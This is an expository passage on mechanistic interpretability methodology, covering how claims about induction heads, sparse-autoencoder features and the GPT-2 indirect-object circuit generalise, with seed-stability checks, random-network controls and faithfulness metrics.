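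Trott considers only the functional respect strictly necessary, since different systems often do the same thing in different ways, as in evolutionary biology. Agreement in the other respects adds confidence. For induction heads, there is evidence of agreement in every respect except the configurational, on which Trott knows of no work. But their relational agreement is partly a matter of definition. If researchers call something an induction circuit only when it includes a previous-token head, every induction circuit will have one, so finding it is not evidence of agreement. The degree of agreement can also differ between respects. In Trott's own experiment, previous-token heads varied less across training runs in when they formed than in where they formed.

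Interventional claims do not have their own row. Trott's example of functional correspondence, that knocking out each circuit changes behaviour in similar ways, combines what a circuit computes with how much the network depends on it. These are better kept separate. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports ablations of token-copying heads in four models. In Llama-2-7b, ablating them did not affect accuracy at giving synonyms, but in Pythia-6.9b it damaged performance on synonyms, antonyms and translation. The heads have the same function in both models, but the models seem to depend on them for different things. The synonym result for Llama-2-7b is weak evidence, though, because the model's accuracy was already low and had little room to fall.

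### One inference at a time

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) is about tests of AI systems, but its argument also applies to their internal parts. Reynolds treats projectibility as a property of a single bounded inference, from particular results to particular unobserved cases under stated conditions. A benchmark can support conclusions about further questions of the same type but almost none about professional work. Calling the benchmark itself "projectible" therefore leaves out which inference is meant and under what conditions it holds, and so does calling H projectible.

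Reynolds describes each end of an inference with five entries: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For Wang's ablation of the five heads, the object is GPT-2 small and the population is strings of 128 random tokens, each followed by a copy. The conditions include freezing the heads at their averages, and the outcome is the share of the induction gain that the ablation destroys. The period matters little for GPT-2, which no longer changes, but a lot for a chatbot whose developer keeps updating it. Reynolds wants the population stated as a rule for producing or admitting cases, because a broad name can cover different cases at each end of the inference without readers noticing. "Repeated text", for example, could mean random strings, the chorus of a song or boilerplate in a contract.

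Reynolds's main point is that good inferences do not always join into a good chain. If Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its intended use, then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that makes the first step and then the second.

Sometimes the two steps don't connect because they concern different things. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the tool might omit a crucial case from a fifth of them, and neither study checked for missing cases. Similarly, in interpretability, one team might show that heads found on random strings also copy names in stories, and another that ablating copying heads harms translation. If the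 second team studied a different network and chose its heads by a different method, we can't apply its result to the first team's heads.

A chain of inferences can also fail when the second step starts where the first ends. Suppose that 100 heads score highly on random strings and that 90 of them also copy names in stories. Suppose too that 450 heads copy names in stories, and that ablating any one of 360 of these (80%) damages the network's predictions. It doesn't follow that about 80% of the first 90 matter. They might be exactly the 90 whose ablation does no damage, perhaps because the highest-scoring heads tend to have backups.

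In symbols, let B be a head's score on random strings, D whether it copies names, and Z whether ablating it does damage. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

with the sum running over the possible values d of D. The second study supplies only P(Z | D). That is an adequate substitute if B provides no further information about Z once D is known, and a researcher would need evidence for this.

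Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can accommodate this principle, and presents the contribution as a procedure for finding the joins in the chain that need support. Another option is to skip the chain and collect evidence directly from the target. This is often expensive for a law firm, but researchers who can run the network themselves may only need to ablate the 90 heads.

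### What the evidence can separate

Two people who agree on the source and target can still disagree about what a result showed. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends borrowing three terms from causal inference. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the average share of the induction gain that freezing H removes. The *intervention class* is the set of changes that the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the evidence does not distinguish. For instance, if freezing H reduces the gain, H might do the copying itself or supply something that another head needs in order to copy.

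The result can depend on the choice of intervention, so a claim such as "ablating this head has no effect on copying" may hold for only one kind of ablation. Olsson and colleagues describe two kinds. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets everything after it change. A pattern-preserving ablation also sets the output to zero, but forces every head to keep the attention weights it had when the network was intact. A previous-token head contributes to induction by affecting a later head's attention, so a full ablation would reveal its contribution and a pattern-preserving one would hide it.

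Joshi and colleagues also use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, on which evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

1. Association: do a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse? A successful probe shows that they do. But an earlier layer might send the information to this layer and, by a separate route, to the output, in which case changing this layer would do nothing.
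2. Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, the researchers have a way of controlling refusal under the conditions they tried. They have not shown that it is the only mechanism, or that it will work against new tricks for getting round refusals.
3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

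Researchers can answer some counterfactual questions more easily about networks than in medicine, because they can rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed. Showing that a circuit is *the* mechanism for a behaviour is much harder, because it requires ruling out every other circuit that could produce that behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues examined how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence by rating 186 claims from 50 papers with the help of a language model. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the methods supported, though the share ranged from 34% to 66% across seven language models that rated the same claims. Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about the verb "encodes", which is on the top rung in their rating scheme and the bottom rung in their checklist for researchers. This inconsistency tends to support their complaint, because a reader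 who learns that H "encodes" the previous token cannot tell how anyone tested that claim.

Naming the estimand and the intervention still leaves the assumptions that connect them to the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification". A large patching effect shows that something changed, but it identifies a mechanism only under further conditions. They list three for activation patching:

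- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways (*circuit completeness*).
- Patching does not activate other pathways that were dormant (*pathway exclusivity*).
- The score reflects the behaviour that the claim is about (*metric sufficiency*).

Treating GPT-2 small's five induction heads as the whole copying circuit relies on the first assumption, and Wang's ablation of the larger community shows that this assumption is false. Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. They also want a numbered list of assumptions, with a test or possible counterexample for each and an account of how the conclusions would change if it failed.

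Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of them. They selected those papers themselves, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. They also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the people who rated those papers read only abstracts and basic details, where a section from the main text would not appear. Their recommendation doesn't depend on either result.

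### A grue-like rival

One claim about H's function is that it copies the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. A rival claim is that H does this only when the tokens are common.

Olsson and colleagues write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", where A is the current token and B is the token that followed it earlier in the text. But they calculated their scores on random tokens after excluding the most and least common ones, so the scores don't cover the rarest tokens. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) calculates its induction scores on 1,000 commonly used tokens repeated twice. A perfect score on that test would fit both the claim that the rule applies to all tokens and the claim that it applies only to common ones. Testing more strings of common tokens would not distinguish them, just as examining more emeralds before 2050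 would not distinguish "green" from "grue".

Unlike grue, this rival has a plausible cause. A network gets little training on rare tokens, so it may not learn to represent them distinctly enough for H to match one occurrence with another.

Testing H on repeated strings of rare tokens would distinguish the two claims. Suppose H gives 80% of its attention to the right position when the tokens are common. If it gives 78% when they are rare, and still raises the right token's logit, the rival claim is false. If its attention to the right position falls to 5%, the original claim is false. Researchers need to measure H's own attention and effect on the logits, not the whole network's induction gain, because other heads might copy rare tokens even if H doesn't.

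"Only when the tokens are common" is ambiguous because it could refer to A, B or both. Strings that alternate rare and common tokens would separate these possibilities. If H attends to the wrong place whenever the current token is rare, the problem is in the matching. If it attends to the right place but fails to raise the logit of a rare token, the problem is in the copying.

Some evidence already counts against the rival, though it comes from whole circuits rather than single heads. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found no reliable evidence that five language models use different computations to copy tokens of different frequencies, even though the circuits differed in structure. Success on rare tokens would not rule out other rivals, such as the claim that H copies only if the earlier occurrence was within the last 1,000 tokens. Researchers should concentrate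 on the rivals they have some reason to believe.

### A form to fill in before testing

The form below combines parts of Reynolds's declaration, the checklist by Joshi and colleagues, and Lin and Liu's protocol. Researchers should complete it before they look at results from the target, because afterwards it is easy to adjust the claim to fit them. They should keep the score for each prompt as well as the average because, as Reynolds points out, an average stays the same if half the cases improve by 0.2 and the other half get worse by 0.2. The example column describes the test of H on rare tokens, and its threshold of 0.8 is only an illustration.

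| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that new observations could contradict, and its kind | Functional: H attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises its logit |
| Source | The network and version, the rule for producing inputs, and how researchers found the unit | GPT-2 small; random strings of common tokens, each repeated once; chosen for a high prefix-matching score |
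| Target | The network and version, and the rule for producing the new inputs | GPT-2 small; random strings of rare tokens, each repeated once |
| Differences | Everything that changes between source and target | Token frequency; string length stays the same |
| Quantity | What researchers will measure, and over which cases they will average it | H's attention to the right position, and its effect on the right token's logit, averaged over 500 strings |
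| Intervention | The exact change to the network and the comparison, or "none" | None, so the result will not show whether the network needs H |
| Rivals | Other claims that fit the source, and what would separate them | H copies only common tokens; its scores would collapse on rare ones |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the result to bear on the claim, and what would show that it is false | The word counts used to pick rare tokens resemble the training data; counts from another collection of text might disagree |
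| Verdict | Results that would support the claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved | For each measure, take the ratio of the rare score to the common score. Supported if both 95% intervals lie above 0.8; defeated if either lies below 0.8; otherwise unresolved |
| Limits | Nearby claims that a success would not support | Other networks, longer gaps between repetitions, and any claim about ablation |

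## Checking that the unit does not come from the discovery method

Before researchers test a unit on new cases, they should rerun the discovery method on the same network. If a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in one training run but not in the next, the feature may come from the method, since the network hasn't changed. Testing the feature on new text will not reveal this, because the autoencoder's dictionary is fixed after training and an artefact can appear reliably in every new case.

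Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also put this check first in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They list five principles for inferring mechanisms, all of which come after the question of how far a result depends on how researchers measured it. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results when researchers change how they corrupt the input or which score they use.

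### Do the same features come back?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. To find out how much the seed matters, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and look for the same features in both. The numbering of features is arbitrary, so they compare directions instead, using cosine similarity:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

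This is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Matching each feature to its most similar counterpart in the other dictionary can give several features the same partner. The *Hungarian algorithm* avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. In practice the two methods give similar results.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and paired their features one to one. Each feature has an encoder direction, which is used to compute the feature's strength from the activation, and a decoder direction, which is the feature's entry in the dictionary. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner by both directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for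 each. Only 42% of features met this standard. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia MLP and found that about 35% of a typical run's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well which passages would activate it. The feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10.

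### The case for better consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that researchers can measure consistency and improve it. Their score is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries A and B, each with n features:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum runs over the pairs, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. On Pythia 160M, a *TopK* SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero, reached 0.80.

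The 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of features that recurred. If seven pairs out of ten have a similarity of 1 and the other three have 0.33, the average is 0.80 and 70% of the features match at a threshold of 0.7. If all ten pairs have a similarity of 0.80, the average is also 0.80, but every feature matches. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve, not what to expect from a downloaded SAE.

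Similarity also differed greatly between common and rare features. It averaged 0.96 for features that were active on more than about 27,000 tokens per million, but 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4 per million. The overall average therefore gives little assurance about a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of dangerous request.

Song and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if three conditions hold. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly using k features at a time, the data is varied enough, and neither dictionary can produce the same activation from two different combinations of k features. Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem shows why consistency is possible but does not guarantee it.

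One of their simulations suggests that inconsistent features need not be wrong. They generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 dictionary entries. Each dictionary contained close matches to the true features, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between dictionaries was lower, at 0.77. Different runs had filled the spare entries in different but acceptable ways.

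### When a subspace recurs and its features do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match:

p = (number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

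They called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. In their comparison across models and layers, 45% were stable and 8% were unstable for the same layer and dictionary size. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

The type of SAE affects how consistent its features are, but studies disagree about which type is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the active features, were more consistent than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, only 0.3% of a standard SAE's features were unstable, but it reproduced 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with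 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. The studies tuned their SAEs differently and measured consistency differently, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, researchers have to measure stability for the SAE they are using.

Unstable features seem to matter less to the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, GPT-2's predictions worsened much more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. Unstable features also tend to have labels about spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while labels of stable features more often describe phrases or grammatical roles.

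The unstable features rarely recur individually, but the *subspace* they occupy, meaning the set of all directions that can be built by combining them, is similar from run to run, so they are not just noise. For example, suppose one run finds two directions on a flat plane, at compass bearings of 0° and 60°, and another run finds two at 110° and 310°. The closest pairs are 50° apart, with a cosine of 0.64, so no directions match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet the two directions from either run can be combined to describe every point on the plane.

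Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features independent directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 on the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but it doesn't show that the mechanism produces all the unstable features in GPT-2.

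If only the subspace recurs, it is the better candidate for a unit. The claim "this direction means words beginning with Tro" is about the axes one run produced, whereas "removing this subspace makes the network worse at completing rare words" could hold whichever axes a run produces, and researchers could test it on new text. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude from the experiment that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and revise it when something at another level proves more stable.

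Treating subspaces rather than individual features as the units has a drawback, which is that the subspaces can be very large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features of GPT-2 have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768. That is lower than for stable features, but a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of an average direction. Overlap between runs is therefore interesting only if it is well above that level, and we learn little about what the network is computing from a unit with hundreds of dimensions.

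### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

The researcher must also choose how many features the dictionary holds. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is known as *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for base64 text (computer data written as ordinary characters) split into three in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits.

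In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size yields a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some overlapped with features already there. Others improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so that dictionary had been incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

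Making the dictionary larger does not solve the problem, because larger dictionaries also contain combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with a feature for each colour and each shape has six features, two of which must be active to represent a blue square. A dictionary with a feature for each coloured shape has nine, but only one must be active, so training that rewards sparsity favours it. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the first one's directions, so these decompositions are incomplete.

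Split features can still be units. The categories "copper" and "metal" both support predictions about new samples, such as that they will conduct electricity. In the same way, a base64 feature and a narrower one for digits in base64 could both be projectible. Leask and colleagues do rule out the claim that an SAE of some particular size has found *the* features of the network. A combination such as "blue square" also counts as a separate unit only if it predicts something that "blue" and "square" together do not.

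Dictionary size has no consistent effect on seed stability. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of a Pythia model.

### Good labels from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They were testing whether a clear label that predicts when a feature will be active on new passages is good evidence that the network has learned the corresponding concept.

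They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix the same. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. The third was the model before training. As another control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

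A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. To score the labels, it read passages with highlighted tokens and judged from the label whether those tokens activated the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability of ranking a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

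The likely reason is that a random network still treats a given word similarly each time. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9b, for instance, one SAE feature responded to the word "papers". The label is easy to write and works on new passages, so a functional claim about the feature projects even though the network has learned nothing about papers. Heap and colleagues concede that the SAE may describe a random network faithfully, since passing on the identity of a word is a simple kind of computation. But if so, a high score cannot show that a feature reflects anything the network learned in training.

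Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the two. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. In trained networks H rose in later layers, and some features had good labels despite responding to many different words. In random networks it stayed low, and features that responded to more words tended to have worse labels. So a good label on a feature with high H is better evidence than a good label on a feature for a single word.

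Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8. In a third they fixed the encoder. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

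| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The success of directions that hardly moved may also help explain why seeds matter so much. If an SAE can do well by staying close to its starting point, different starting points will lead to different dictionaries.

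Stability across seeds is a better filter. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had good labels. A dictionary fixed at random directions would also fail this test, because another seed would produce unrelated directions. But the seeds must differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, so a match between two of them may partly reflect their common starting point.

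### Many circuits for one small network

Circuits raise a similar problem, because researchers can find several circuits in one network that all pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

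They tried both usual strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate such as AND or OR, requiring every reading to agree with the neuron's activations and with the readings of the neurons that feed it. This gave 45,543 valid interpretations, about 536 per circuit.

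One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we set the limit at 0.7.

The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate results. Researchers use activation patching to check that changing these neurons affects the output as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 perfect-scoring ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

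As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training the network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, presumably because fewer neurons were left idle. A language model is far larger but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how many interpretations it would have. In one bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

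These counts overstate the variety somewhat, because a circuit that works perfectly and still works with one more harmless connection is counted twice. But double counting doesn't explain the different algorithms or the different readings of a single circuit. Testing on new cases wouldn't help either, since XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that Méloux and colleagues added. All 85 circuits have already passed on those four.

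### Can several decompositions be correct?

One reply is that this doesn't matter, because a system can have more than one correct description. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

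The reply works well for many of the cases above. Two sets of axes for the same plane do not contradict each other, and neither do a broad feature and the narrow ones it splits into. The neuron that can be read as both AND and OR responds to how many inputs are 1, and both readings describe that roughly but accurately.

It works less well when the descriptions disagree about what would happen under an intervention. Suppose one researcher says that a network computes XOR through the three neurons on the left, and another says it uses the three on the right. Each set might be able to compute XOR alone. But if the first researcher means that the network depends on the left-hand neurons, then ablating them should destroy its performance, and the claim is false if it doesn't. Researchers have a practical need to choose between two accounts only when the accounts disagree about an input or intervention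 they care about, and they can then test that case by experiment.

Song and colleagues add a practical objection to tolerating too many decompositions. If each run yields different features, researchers have to label the features again after every run, and nobody can check anyone else's findings about a particular feature. A decomposition that recurs is more useful, even if it isn't the only correct one.

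### How to run the check

The field has no agreed standard for this check. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the results above.

1. **Rerun the SAE with at least five new seeds.** Keep the network, data and settings the same. A feature with only an even chance of recurring would turn up in all five runs about 3% of the time, since 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. If an important conclusion rests on the feature, 29 reruns are better, because even a feature that recurs 90% of the time would appear in all of them less than 5% of the time. Researchers who screened thousands of features to find a stable one should test it again on fresh runs, as some will have passed by luck.

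2. **Use a cosine of 0.7 as the minimum for a match, and report the result at 0.9 too.** In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15, so matches at 0.7 are very unlikely to be chance. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length, compared with 81% at 0.9. It is also worth checking that the matched features are active on the same passages.

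3. **If the feature does not recur, test its subspace.** Compare the overlap between runs with the overlap expected from random subspaces of the same dimension. If the subspace passes, restate the claim so that it concerns the subspace. If it fails as well, there is little reason to go on to new data.

4. **Repeat the search with dictionaries half and twice the size.** Splitting does not disqualify a feature, but the claim should say which size it concerns.

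5. **Run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network, and on the real network with a random dictionary.** Redraw the weights so that each matrix keeps its mean and variance. If the controls yield features with equally good scores, those scores are not evidence that the network learned the feature.

6. **For a circuit, look for a rival.** A new seed may change nothing, because many circuit searches involve no randomness. Researchers can instead draw a new sample of prompts from the same source, change the method of ablation, and repeat the search while forbidding it to use one of the circuit's main components. If that produces a different circuit with the same faithfulness, the claim to take to new prompts is that the original circuit is sufficient for the task, not that it is the network's only way of doing it.

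## Testing a circuit on new prompts for the same task

Once a rerun of the discovery method has found the same circuit, researchers can test it on prompts that weren't used to find it. The mildest test keeps the network and the task the same and changes only how the prompts present the task. A circuit that fails even this test may still explain the network's behavior on the original prompts, but its name is too broad.

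### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers have run this test most often on a circuit in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification*. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit in 2022 and argued that it carries out a simple algorithm, which Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise in three steps:

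1. Find all the names in the text (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

At the second "John", attention heads called duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". At the end of the prompt, name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In the original tests, the circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference between the two names.

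We can use the algorithm to make predictions that go well beyond those tests. It should work for any place, object or wording, because it doesn't depend on them. It should also fail if both names occur twice, because step 2 would then remove both.

### Success where the algorithm should fail

Nainani and colleagues tested the second prediction. In their DoubleIO prompts, the sentence "Mary was happy" comes before the mention of John's gift, so each name occurs twice. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. The table gives the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Faithfulness is the circuit's average difference divided by the full network's.

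| Prompts | Full network | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

A logit difference of 2.12 means GPT-2 small favours Mary over John by odds of about eight to one (e^2.12 ≈ 8.3) on prompts where the algorithm produces no answer. The network must therefore be doing something other than running the algorithm, at least on these prompts. More surprisingly, the circuit does better than the full network.

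The circuit's extra success comes from the way researchers isolate it. Kevin Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by token positions as well as by heads. Only one name occurs twice in the original prompts, so the only path they kept through the duplicate-token and induction heads starts at the second "John". To test the circuit, researchers replace the signals on every path outside it with averages. On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. The heads can detect only the repetition of "John", so the circuit suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

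Nainani and colleagues call this effect *S2 hacking*, after the subject's second occurrence. They traced much of it to one S-inhibition head. In the full network, this head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it concentrates on "John", so the circuit solves the task in a way the full network does not.

Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. Both new circuits contained every head in the original, and their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is reasonable as a structural claim, since the same heads recur, but the functional claim about the three-step algorithm did not project. The faithfulness score of 2.586 is not evidence for either claim, because a score far above 1 is as much a mismatch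 with the network as a score far below 1.

### Failure on ordinary prompts

The first prediction, that the place and object do not matter, also ran into trouble in 2024. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept to the original kind of prompt and looked for the cases where the circuit did worst. They replaced each signal outside the circuit with its value on a second, "corrupted" prompt containing different names. They then compared the probabilities that the circuit and the full network gave to every possible next token, using the *KL divergence*:

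D = Σ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the network's probability for token t and q(t) is the circuit's. D is zero when the two are equal for every token. If the network gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean that it gave 0.6%.

When the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the original, the average divergence was 0.59, but the highest in a million cases was 8.83. In one of the ten worst cases, the prompt described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and Jacob giving a necklace to someone. The network's top answer was "Stephen", while the circuit's was "Jacob". When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed the corrupted prompt to have a different place and object, the average rose to 5.15, and in most of the ten worst cases the circuit's top answer was "them".

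The paper defends the freer pairing because the claimed algorithm ignores places and objects. This pairing is a fair test of the algorithm, but it is harsher than changing the prompt alone because it gives the circuit conflicting information about the scene. The bad cases in which places and objects match are therefore stronger evidence against the circuit.

The circuit did especially badly with the words "kiss" and "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. This explanation is speculative, because the dataset had only eight objects and "basketball" also appears several times among the worst cases.

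Not all circuits fail like this. The same study tested a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. With matched prompts, its average divergence was 0.08 and its worst was 0.60. Even in the ten worst cases, its top answer was a valid year.

The two results for the indirect-object circuit are compatible because the studies measured different things. Nainani and colleagues measured the difference between the scores for two names, averaged over 200 prompts. A circuit can do well on that measure and still give "them" a higher score than either name, or score the wrong name higher on a few prompts.

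Researchers can check a circuit's bad cases with relatively few prompts. If they draw 59 prompts for the task at random, the chance that all of them avoid the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the worst score in their sample is among the worst 5% of scores for all such prompts.

### How ablation changes the score

A third study from 2024 questioned the original 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect-object circuit after changing how they ablated the rest of the network. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. Three choices mattered:

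- Researchers can ablate a whole component or only particular connections from it. Ablating connections gave higher scores.
- They can replace a signal with its average over many corrupted prompts or with its value on just one. Using one prompt gave lower scores.
- They can spare the circuit's components only at the token positions where the circuit is supposed to use them, or at every position. Ignoring the distinction between positions gave lower scores.

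Ablating individual connections at specific positions best matches what Kevin Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, but it gave a median score well over 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's score was also higher when calculated the second way, and that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent.

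No single ablation method is correct, because the choice of method partly defines the task. Setting a signal to zero removes all the information it carries, while replacing it with its value on a similar prompt removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, a circuit tested by replacement only has to determine which name, because the rest of the network can still indicate that a name should come next. A circuit tested with zeros has to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is.

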